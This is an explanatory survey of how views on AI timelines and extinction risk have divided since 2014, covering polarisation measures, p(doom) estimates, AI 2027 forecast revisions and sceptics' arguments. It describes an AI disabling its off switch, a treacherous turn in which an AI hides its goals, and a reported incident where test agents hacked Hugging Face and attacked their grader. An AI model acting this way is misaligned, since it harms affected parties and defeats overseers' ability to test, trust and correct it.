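# How expert and public views on AI timelines and risk have divided since 2014

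## What is in dispute and what counts as polarisation

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), and the philosophers, economists, company founders and journalists who follow their work, disagree about when AI will match or exceed human abilities and how dangerous that would be. Among those who expect it within a few years, some fear it and others look forward to it. Others think it is generations away, or that discussing it draws attention away from harm AI already does. Commentators sometimes call the disagreement polarised, but that word has at least five meanings, and AI experts could be polarised in one sense and hardly at all in another.

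The public dispute dates from about 2014, when an old argument reached the press. The mathematician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that beat people at every such activity could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion, and people now use the term for any rapid growth in AI ability that comes from AI systems improving their successors. For decades the idea stayed with a few computer scientists, science-fiction readers and, later, some online forums and small institutes. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, arguing that AI far beyond the best humans in essentially all cognitive tasks could end humanity's control of its own future. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave public warnings the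 same year, and researchers published an open letter in January 2015. Earlier warnings didn't produce a lasting public argument with recognisable sides, although Alan Turing had said in 1951 that he expected machines to take control.

### When, and how bad

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, introduced its online *Superintelligence survey* with a sentence that combined two questions: if and when machines will outperform people at every intellectual task, and whether people should welcome it. People often answer these questions together, but it helps to separate them.

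A timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. It works best as a set of probabilities by year, because a single date leaves out how likely the person thinks earlier and later dates are. Two researchers may both see a 50% chance by 2045, while one sees a 20% chance by 2030 and the other sees 1%. They would give a government very different advice about the next few years.

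Two AI timelines conflict only if they refer to the same level of ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but definitions vary. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, told the 111 AI experts he surveyed that AGI meant systems better at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists. AI Impacts, a research group that runs large surveys of AI researchers, avoids the term and asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which it defines as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which every occupation could run without people. Superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense, is more capable than ordinary AGI. The same person can give quite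 different dates for these four milestones without being inconsistent.

Views on risk are usually expressed as p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term began as half-joking shorthand in online discussions. Many of the feared outcomes involve loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates from 0% for Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, to almost 100% for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the safety researcher Paul Christiano are listed at about 50%.

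These estimates differ very widely, but the people who gave them weren't all answering the same question. Christiano gave a 50% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about 20% for extinction. Hinton has given more than 50% as his own impression and 10–20% after allowing for other people's views.

There is also a timeline hidden inside many of these figures. Leaving aside catastrophes from weaker systems, a p(doom) for this century is a product:

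P(doom by 2100) = P(AGI by 2100) × P(catastrophe, given AGI by 2100)

Two researchers can report the same p(doom) while disagreeing about how likely AGI is and how dangerous it would be. One might put the arrival of AGI at 90% and the chance of catastrophe, if it arrives, at 10%. Another might put them at 15% and 60%. Both would report a p(doom) of 9%. *The Economics of p(doom)* splits the estimate further, into four component probabilities, and offers combinations that would reproduce well-known estimates. These combinations are reconstructions based loosely on what the experts have said, so they may not match the experts' actual reasoning.

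Once the risk question carries the condition "if it arrives", it becomes logically independent of the timeline, and the two make a grid.

| | Expects grave danger | Expects benefit, or danger that people can manage |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI soon | There is little time left to learn how to control it | Build it, and fix the faults along the way |
| Human-level AI distant or never | The problem is real, and there is time to work on it | Worrying now is premature |

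Bostrom's book belongs near the lower left cell, because he wrote that his argument didn't depend on a breakthrough being close. The two columns don't separate optimists from pessimists in the ordinary sense, since both groups see the same potential benefits and disagree about the odds of getting them. Vice's *The Divide Between People Who Hate and Love Artificial Intelligence* points out that the people most worried about superintelligence also think it could be wonderful for the world if its goals matched ours.

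Some experts fit neither column well. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes three opinions on loss of control: that it is implausible, that it is likely, and that it is unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention anyway. A person with the last opinion gives a low probability and may still back the same precautions as someone who gives a high one. (The same document records broad agreement that the general-purpose systems known at the time posed no significant risk of this kind. The split concerned future systems.)

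Some people object to classifying views by AGI timeline and extinction risk alone. Many of them work in AI ethics, the research community concerned mainly with fairness, accountability and present social harms. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic AI risk, one respondent replied that the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another pointed to slow structural damage, such as fake news and rising inequality. These answers concern what deserves attention first and imply no particular date for AGI. A questionnaire that covers only timelines and the likelihood of extinction may group such a respondent with an executive who wants to build as fast as possible, since both could give a p(doom) near zero. Yet the two may disagree as much as any pair in the sample about what anyone should do about AI companies.

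### Five senses of polarisation

Sociologists had a similar problem with American politics in the 1990s, when talk of a "culture war" was common but few people had checked whether the evidence supported it. In *Have Americans' Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996) analysed about twenty years of answers to two national surveys. They found little evidence of growing polarisation, except in attitudes to abortion and between people who identified as Republicans and as Democrats. They defined polarisation using four properties, which *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of how researchers model opinion, describes as still in use.

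Dispersion is how far apart people's answers are. DiMaggio and colleagues measured it with the variance, which reflects how much two randomly chosen respondents are likely to differ. An average doesn't show this. In *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries*, Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026) placed 1.14 million people on common scales of political attitude. They found that Israel and South Korea had almost the same average level of social liberalism, but Israeli opinion was more than two and a half times as spread out. Similarly, a median AGI date doesn't by itself show whether experts agree.

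Bimodality means that answers gather around two separate values with few people in between, which is closer to what most people picture when they hear "polarised". DiMaggio and colleagues cared about the empty middle because people in the middle can broker between extremes. *Opinion dynamics* notes that spread and bimodality coincide in the limiting cases of total consensus and two equal camps at opposite ends. Between those cases they can differ, because a population can spread evenly over a wide range without forming camps, or split into two tight camps that are quite close together.

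The 1996 measure of bimodality was kurtosis, a statistic for the shape of a distribution:

k = [Σ(x − m)⁴ / N] / s⁴ − 3

Here x is each answer, m the mean, s the standard deviation and N the number of people. A normal bell curve scores 0. If half the people sit at one value and half at another, everyone is exactly one standard deviation from the mean, so the fraction equals 1 and k is −2, the lowest possible score. Kurtosis therefore works for equal camps, but *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index* (2024) recounts Mouw and Sobel's 2001 objection that it doesn't measure bimodality. If 90% of people sit at one value and 10% at another, k rises to about +5, which on the 1996 reading indicates consensus. This is a serious flaw for AI, where a small, very worried minority facing a large unworried majority is one of the patterns researchers would most want to detect. Ibrahim and colleagues instead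 use Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far the data depart from the nearest single-peaked distribution. Even this test needs care with p(doom), because people round their probabilities, and a bump at 50% may include many who mean "no idea".

DiMaggio and colleagues use the term "constraint" for the correlation between people's answers to different questions, which lets you predict a person's view on one issue from their view on another. They explain its importance with a thought experiment in which everybody takes an extreme position on every issue but chooses which extreme by tossing a coin for each. Every issue, taken alone, is then as polarised as it could be, but no two lasting sides can form, because people who disagree on one issue are as likely as not to agree on the next. They expected such a world to produce gridlock rather than civil strife. Baldassarri and Gelman (2007),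 in *Partisans without constraint*, later defined polarisation as rising correlation between attitudes on different issues.

Field's survey shows how easy it is to confuse this sense with the previous one. He reports that experts cluster into two world views, AI as a "controllable tool" and AI as an "uncontrollable agent", and *The Economics of p(doom)* cites him for two "polarized camps". His evidence is a network of correlations. People who think that catastrophic risks are overstated also tend to think that future AIs will be tools without goals and that we can always switch them off. These correlations show constraint, though it is fairly loose in places, since he drew a link wherever the correlation reached 0.25, a level at which one answer accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. They don't test whether opinion has two peaks. On whether catastrophic risks are overstated,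 his respondents averaged 3.13 on a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.19. Those figures are consistent with either a single broad peak or two groups, one at "disagree" and the other at "agree".

His study has two more limitations as evidence on the grid. Its timelines record when respondents think people *should* build AGI, not when they expect it, so the study can't show whether those who expect AGI soon are also the ones who fear it. One statement he put to respondents, that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", combines a claim about the date with one about the danger.

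Consolidation is the alignment of opinion with group membership, such as party or religion in American politics and perhaps employer or research field in AI. DiMaggio and colleagues expected conflict between groups only if the group averages differed substantially and the members of each group agreed with one another. A group that disagrees internally can't easily put up a spokesman. In Field's sample, AI safety researchers were far firmer than academics or industry staff in rejecting the idea that risks are overstated, but there were only about ten safety researchers, and most came from one fellowship programme.

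The 1996 paper treats polarisation as a matter of how much people disagree and deliberately excludes how noisily they do it. Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes (2012), in *Affect, Not Ideology*, thought that this missed the main development in American politics, which was that Republicans and Democrats had come to dislike each other. They measured the dislike with "feeling thermometers", on which respondents rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and by asking how people would feel if a son or daughter married a supporter of the other party. Policy views explained the hostility only weakly. This is consistent with psychology experiments in which people favour their own group even when the groups are based on something as trivial as a tendency to overestimate the number of dots. Iyengar et al. (2019) contrast this emotional sense, affective polarisation, with the distance between policy positions,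 which researchers have long measured. In AI the visible sign of affective polarisation is name-calling, and Field mentions "doomer" and "accelerationist" as examples. Online insults are weak evidence of how widespread the dislike is, because a few people can supply most of them.

Any of the five can describe a state (how divided people are at one moment) or a process (people becoming more divided over time). A claim that AI experts have polarised *since 2014* describes a process, so supporting it requires asking comparable people the same question more than once.

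| Sense | What would count as evidence among AI experts |
|---|---|
| Spread | Experts who answer one identically worded question give dates or probabilities that lie far apart |
| Two peaks | Answers gather at two distinct values, with few experts in between |
| Answers that go together | An expert's timeline predicts their p(doom), and both predict whether they want AI development to slow down |
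| Opinions that follow group membership | Safety researchers, ethics researchers and company engineers differ on average and agree among themselves |
| Hostility between groups | Experts rate the other side coldly or refuse to work with it, beyond what their disagreement on the facts would explain |

Evidence of one kind of polarisation is poor evidence of another. Ibrahim and colleagues ranked countries by how spread out opinions were, how far they clustered around two peaks, and how well people's social and economic positions lined up. The three rankings were only weakly related. The correlation was −0.15 between spread and two peaks, −0.08 between two peaks and alignment, and 0.28 between spread and alignment. Those figures come from a preprint about national publics, and a few thousand specialists who read each other's papers may behave differently. The preprint's finding about measurement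 error probably does apply to specialists, though. Such error made up 35–40% of the raw variation within countries, and publics that had answered fewer questions looked more divided than they were. Surveys of AI experts often rely on one or two questions per topic, about events nobody has seen, so some of the spread they record is likely to be noise.

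## The view that superhuman AI may come soon and escape control

This camp holds that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, "the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth will die", as Nate Soares puts it in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit devoted to alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He regards "at least a 10% chance of human extinction" as a slightly weaker version of the same view.

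Almost nobody in the camp thinks today's chatbots could do this. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, considers them a low extinction risk. He worries about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves. In September 2026 he wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him alongside others who share his worry but disagree about the odds.

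### From rising ability to loss of control

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. AI abilities are rising fast, and nothing obvious stops them at the human level.
2. AI that can do AI research could make them rise faster still.
3. Training may give a system goals that its developers didn't intend.
4. Most goals give a capable system a reason to resist anyone who tries to stop it.
5. Nobody yet has a reliable way to control a system more capable than its makers.

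People who think superhuman AI may come soon mostly cite trends. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting non-profit AI Futures Project, does so in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He argues that people have often said deep learning was about to hit a wall, and that it got past every barrier they named within a couple of years. He thinks the most plausible remaining barrier is that AI needs far more data than people do to learn the same thing. But he expects this to matter less in AI research, where developers can generate data in bulk.

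The idea that AI could speed up its own development is Good's intelligence explosion, which Bostrom developed at length in 2014. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, but only on the less often quoted condition that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?*). The rest of the argument is about why the machine might not be docile.

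Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a machine wouldn't become kind just by becoming more intelligent. His best-known illustration is an AI that sets out to make paperclips and ends up turning everything, including people, into paperclips. The argument shows that a dangerous combination is possible, but not that training is likely to produce one.

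Two later books try to supply the missing part. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), stressed that people are bad at stating what they want, so a machine that pursues a fixed objective literally may do great harm in the process. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, went further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that even a well-chosen objective wouldn't help much, because developers grow neural networks through training and can't inspect or choose the goals that result. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because it supplied energy, only for people to invent sweeteners with no calories.

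The step about resistance also comes from Bostrom, who built on earlier work by Steve Omohundro. Whatever a system's goal is, the system will usually achieve more of it by staying on, keeping that goal and acquiring resources. Russell's example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't do that if it's switched off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch. Russell drew a more hopeful conclusion than Yudkowsky and Soares. He proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want, because such a machine could treat a person's attempt to switch it off as evidence that it was making a mistake.

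An AI that has a reason to resist may still be unable to win. The Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* summarises a ranking of doomsday scenarios by the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who thinks the paperclip story confuses intelligence with power. He expects even a very capable AI to run into planning rules, lawsuits and public anger long before it could remake the planet. Geoffrey Hinton answers that it could do a great deal of harm without anyone's permission, by persuading people, designing viruses or attacking computer systems. The five steps don't settle how much power intelligence would give an AI, and this is one of the weaker parts of the written argument.

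### What holders now point to

In 2014 the case for this view rested almost entirely on reasoning about hypothetical machines, but its defenders can now discuss real ones. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, ties each part of the argument to behaviour that researchers have already seen. An example is specification gaming, in which a system scores well by following the letter of its instructions while defeating their purpose.

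The incident they cite most in 2026 is the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked the company without being asked to. Shapshak (2026) reports in *AI safety warnings finally heard* that about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and tried to break into the "grader" that scored their performance. He quotes a description of them as "a fanatically devoted collective". Kokotajlo draws a general lesson in a post reproduced in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. He writes, "They can't even align or control their AIs today", and says future AIs will be smarter and harder to understand.

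This is good evidence for the step about unintended goals, because the agents pursued the score when OpenAI wanted an honest test. It is weaker evidence that AI systems will resist shutdown. According to the same description, some agents sacrificed themselves for the group. That fits Bostrom's theory well enough, since he expected machines to protect their goals, and themselves only as a means to those goals. But it isn't an example of a machine fighting for its survival, and people did find out about the attack.

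### Can anyone test it?

Critics object that the theory can't be disproved, because its proponents can treat an AI's misbehavior as confirmation of the danger and say that a well-behaved AI may be hiding its intentions.

Luisa Rodriguez put a version of this to Kokotajlo, asking why developers couldn't keep fixing faults as they appear, since OpenAI would learn from Hugging Face and make a repeat less likely. He replied that some failures "only become apparent and obvious after it's too late". A system that understands its situation and has different goals from its makers has a reason to hide the difference until hiding it no longer matters. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. Grey and Segerie add that people can't learn from an existential catastrophe in the ordinary way, because by definition humanity does not recover from one.

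Kokotajlo's reply explains why a clean test record should reassure people less than they might hope, but such a record still counts for something. To use invented numbers, suppose someone thinks a system is 50% likely to have hidden goals. Suppose also that a system with hidden goals would do something alarming during testing 20% of the time, and that a system without them would do something equally alarming 2% of the time, through ordinary error. Bad behaviour would then raise the probability of hidden goals from 50% to about 91%, while good behaviour would lower it to about 45%. It is reasonable for bad behaviour to change the estimate more than good behaviour does, and the difference grows as systems get better at hiding their goals. But anyone who counts Hugging Face as evidence for the danger has to count good behaviour as some evidence against it.

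Other parts of the case are easier to check. Researchers can measure how fast AI abilities rise, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how often training produces goals nobody wanted, but they cannot safely test in advance whether a system that could take over would try to do so. Kokotajlo's group has also graded its own predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the forecast pace.

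### Numbers without a model

Hinton said on the BBC in September 2026, when asked about a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade, that it "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", but also that nobody knows how to estimate it. His earlier estimate of 10–20% covered the next thirty years, according to Joop's opinion column *Als AI één kans op vijf heeft om ons te vernietigen*. When an interviewer asked Soares whether people might not be around in ten years, he answered "More than 50% that we don't have a decade", according to Business Today's *'AI could end humanity in...'*.

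Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества* reports how Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, explains his estimate of the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. For some years he put it between 10% and 90% and felt unable to narrow it down. He then decided that the honest thing was to take the middle of that range.

| Person | Stated chance | Outcome | Period or condition | Reported by |
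|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 10% "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | International Business Times |
| Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | International Business Times |
| Irving | About 50% | Superintelligence kills everyone | Mainly because of what people do in the next few years to a decade | Glavred |
| Kokotajlo | More likely than not | AIs turn on people | Under current conditions | Rodriguez and Cox |
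| Max Tegmark, physicist | "Way above 50%" | People lose control | Next few decades, if the race is unrestrained | CBS News |
| Soares | Over 50% | Humanity doesn't have another decade | Within ten years | Business Today |
| Yudkowsky | Near certain | Everyone dies | If anyone builds superhuman AI by present methods | International Business Times |

Yudkowsky is nearly certain that superhuman AI would cause human extinction if someone built it, but he could still think extinction this decade unlikely if he expected a ban to succeed. Tegmark's figure is for loss of control, which people might survive.

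None of the figures in the table comes from a calculation. A weather forecaster who says 30% can check whether it rained on about 30% of thousands of similar days, but no such record exists for superintelligence. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that the psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by having them define an outcome, set a deadline and wait, and that this method fails when the outcome is human extinction because nobody would be left to check. There is therefore no way to test whether Hinton's 10% is more accurate than Hubinger's "more than 10%".

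People can still use a figure like this to express how strongly they believe something and to guide a decision. If Irving finds every value from 10% to 90% equally plausible, his probability for the event is the average, 50%, and he should make the same single yes-or-no bet as someone whose well-tested model gives 50%. But one surprising experiment might then change Irving's probability a lot and the other person's very little.

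The philosopher Carissa Véliz is harsher, saying in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", and so convey little about the world. She is right that the scatter shows the lack of a shared method. But if we are clueless, we have no grounds for a low estimate either, and could hardly justify ignoring the risk.

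Harford suggests watching smaller losses. He describes a project, with Tetlock's involvement, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI disasters of many sizes, starting at a billion pounds or a thousand lives lost. They put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. People can observe the small disasters and may learn something from them about the large ones. This approach is sensible if large disasters tend to follow small ones of the same kind, but Kokotajlo, who worries about hidden failures, fears that the worst disaster might not follow that pattern.

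### How the dates in "AI 2027" moved

Two members of the camp have kept a public record of their forecasts of dates, which makes these easier to follow. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research during 2027 and soon has superintelligence. In one ending AI wipes out humanity, and in the other a small committee ends up controlling the superintelligence.

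*AI 2027* was meant to follow the broad course of events its writers thought most likely, but they knew that many of the details were improbable. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, recalls in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals their fictional AIs end up with. The story needed specific goals, and any exact guess was likely to be wrong.

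The year in the title was closer to a most likely year than to the firm prediction many readers took it for. The most likely year can fall well before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. When newspapers later reported that the AI Futures Project had pushed back doomsday, its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that several had exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with a new median.

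The change was still real, and it then reversed. The table uses the group's own milestones. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is AI so capable that a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI.

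| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | AGI | About 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
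| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

During 2025 Kokotajlo moved his forecast later because events were running slower than the scenario, and Lifland moved his later partly because he corrected errors in the group's forecasting model. In spring 2026 both moved their forecasts earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) relied heavily on the time horizon, a measure by the research non-profit METR of the longest tasks an AI can complete, in human working time. They had thought the time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. Because of new models, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo, impressed by a new Anthropic model, also cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

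By August they had a second method, which shows how much can hang on one uncertain input. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months to automated coder = d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

In this formula, u is the current uplift, U is the uplift that marks the coder's arrival, and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's central guesses were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5, which give 21 months, or May 2028. With u = 4, the figure Anthropic's staff reported in an internal survey, the date becomes September 2027. With u = 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest plausible value, it becomes spring 2030.

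The biggest jump came in November, after METR reported that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up that large by then less than a 4% chance. They said their model had been wrong, and all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. Lifland's median forecast had been about 2030.

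The new date depends heavily on one report about one company. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed much from the published version, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Even Zvi, a sympathetic commentator, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*, and worried that people were overreacting.

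Forecasters who respond to new evidence will change their estimates, so not every revision is a failure. In August, Lifland's 10–90% range for the arrival of the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, which allowed for large surprises in both directions.

### Delay or halt

All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so the AI Futures Project doesn't treat its dates as inevitable. *AI 2040*, its second scenario, published in July 2026, recommends a "Plan A" in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

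The deal would ban intelligence explosions and require companies to publish how they train their models, while keeping customers' conversations private. Kokotajlo expects other companies and countries to catch up as a result, so that no single one holds overwhelming power. The plan also calls for destroying the data centres built since the agreement if it breaks down. Computing power would keep accumulating during a pause, so a race that restarted later would otherwise go much faster than the one the pause had stopped.

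MIRI wants a stricter approach than Plan A. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances until development can proceed without catastrophic risk, with no target year. The difference is smaller than it seems, because Plan A also lets the pause continue if alignment remains unsolved. Plan A estimates a 5–20% chance that it, or something like it, will happen. Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopted it, but he recommends it because he thinks every alternative is worse.

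## The view that human-level AI is far off or will change society slowly

People reject forecasts like those in *AI 2027* for different reasons. Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus think today's leading AI systems lack abilities that human-level intelligence needs. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think society would take decades to adopt even very capable AI. Ege Erdil, a forecaster who used to work at the research group Epoch AI, expects AI to transform the economy, but only as chips, data and production grow along with the software. Commentators often conflate these arguments, although evidence against one may not weaken the others. If an AI proves a new theorem, that counts against the claim that AI can't reason, but it has little bearing on how soon a hospital will let AI prescribe drugs.

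### What present methods may lack

In March 2026, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, LeCun said large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were becoming "really good at generating code" but that this was "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". LLMs learn mainly by predicting the next word in a text, and he thinks text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. He also complains that an LLM keeps no lasting memory of its experience and has no good way to predict the results of an action before taking it.

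His alternative is a "world model", which he proposed in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The system first turns what it observes into a compact description of its situation, s. The world model, f, then predicts how that situation would change if the system took an action, a:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

The system can run this prediction forward for many possible sequences of actions, add up a penalty for the situations each would lead to, and carry out the sequence with the lowest total. Most of the difficulty is in learning f. Nobody could predict every pixel of the next ten seconds of a street scene, so LeCun wants the model to predict only the compact description, which can include the cars and omit the fluttering leaves. V-JEPA, the design he prefers, learns from video, as Storyboard18 reports in *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything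 it knows about AI is wrong* (2026).

Even if LeCun is right about LLMs, human-level AI may not be far away. If AI needs a world model, the timeline depends on how soon somebody builds a good enough one, and his own company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to try. Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) quotes him in June ruling out a "country of geniuses in a data center" in 2027, one of his few claims with a deadline. At the same event he made a weaker claim than he had in March, allowing that better language models could be one way past current limits, though "kind of a slow way".

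Marcus puts more weight on reliability. An AI that is right nine times in ten may still save no work if somebody has to check all ten answers to find the wrong one. He thinks neural networks are good at recognising patterns but poor at problems that differ from the ones they trained on. One of his favourite examples is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The same method works for any number of discs, so a person who understands it with three can usually manage four. In 2025, Apple researchers found that LLMs solved small versions of the puzzle but failed on larger ones.

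Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (April 2026) described a follow-up from Tufts University that tested models that control robots. On a three-block version of the puzzle, a hybrid of a neural network and a conventional planning program succeeded 95% of the time, against 34% for the best purely neural model. On a four-block version that was new to all of them, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural models failed. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy. This is decent evidence for hybrids in tasks with fixed rules, where a planning program has an obvious advantage. It is weaker evidence about the largest LLMs, because they are a different kind of system. If Marcus is right about hybrids, human-level AI could arrive sooner than his criticism of LLMs suggests.

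Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, blames four mistakes for experts' repeated expectation that human-level AI will arrive sooner than it does. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) recalls that Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. When hopes like this failed, funding collapsed, and researchers came to call the periods that followed AI winters.

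Melanie Mitchell's 2021 paper "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think" describes four mistakes that lead to overconfident predictions about AI. The first is to treat any success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. Mitchell repeats an earlier comparison to the claim that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the Moon. The second is to assume that what people find easy must be easy for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers do well on intelligence tests but struggle to match a one-year-old's perception and movement. People overlook this because evolution made those skills effortless for them. The third is to use names that mislead researchers themselves. A program may score well on a "reading comprehension" test by finding statistical shortcuts, but the name makes the score look like evidence of understanding. The last is to assume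 that intelligence is entirely in the brain and does not depend on having a body.

Mitchell explains why forecasters might be overconfident, but this doesn't establish how far away human-level AI is. Her point about narrow tasks also fits a chess program better than an LLM, which can translate, write code and discuss contract law. Moravec's paradox may even be a reason to expect faster progress. If mathematics and programming are among the easier tasks for machines, AI could become very good at AI research long before it can tidy a kitchen. The closest Mitchell comes to a forecast in her paper is that the cycle of booms and winters will probably continue.

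### Which claims have aged badly

Some of the critics' old examples now look wrong. LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman in January 2022 that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Chatbots were soon explaining this correctly. In talks the following year he argued that errors would doom LLMs on long answers. If each word has an independent chance e of going wrong, the chance that all n words are right is

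P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each word has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a 1,000-word answer would be right 37% of the time and a 10,000-word answer almost never. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes the system can't notice and fix mistakes. Newer models often can, which is partly why they can finish programming tasks that take people hours.

Marcus has made his predictions easier to check than most. In 2022 Elon Musk said AGI would probably arrive by 2029, and Marcus replied with five things AI still wouldn't be able to do by then. One was to watch a film and explain who the characters are and what motivates them (The Next Web, 2022). Marcus first offered Musk a $100,000 bet, then raised the offer in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022). Musk would have won if AI managed three of the five, but he never accepted. Marcus might have lost the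 bet. In January 2025, forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would manage at least three before 2030, according to *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* on the prediction site Metaculus.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a bet with Marcus. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks they agreed on, and Brundage bet that AI would be able to do eight of them by then. He gives $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus gives $2,000 if Brundage wins, so Brundage would have to be more than 91% sure of winning for the stakes to favour him. Metaculus forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

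In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (September 2026), Marcus wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He said, for example, that machines still make things up. Marcus is a party to the bet, and a panel of judges will decide the result. Only exceptional people can do some of the tasks, such as writing a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. AI could therefore fail the test while doing most jobs better than most people, so a win for Marcus wouldn't show that human-level AI is far away.

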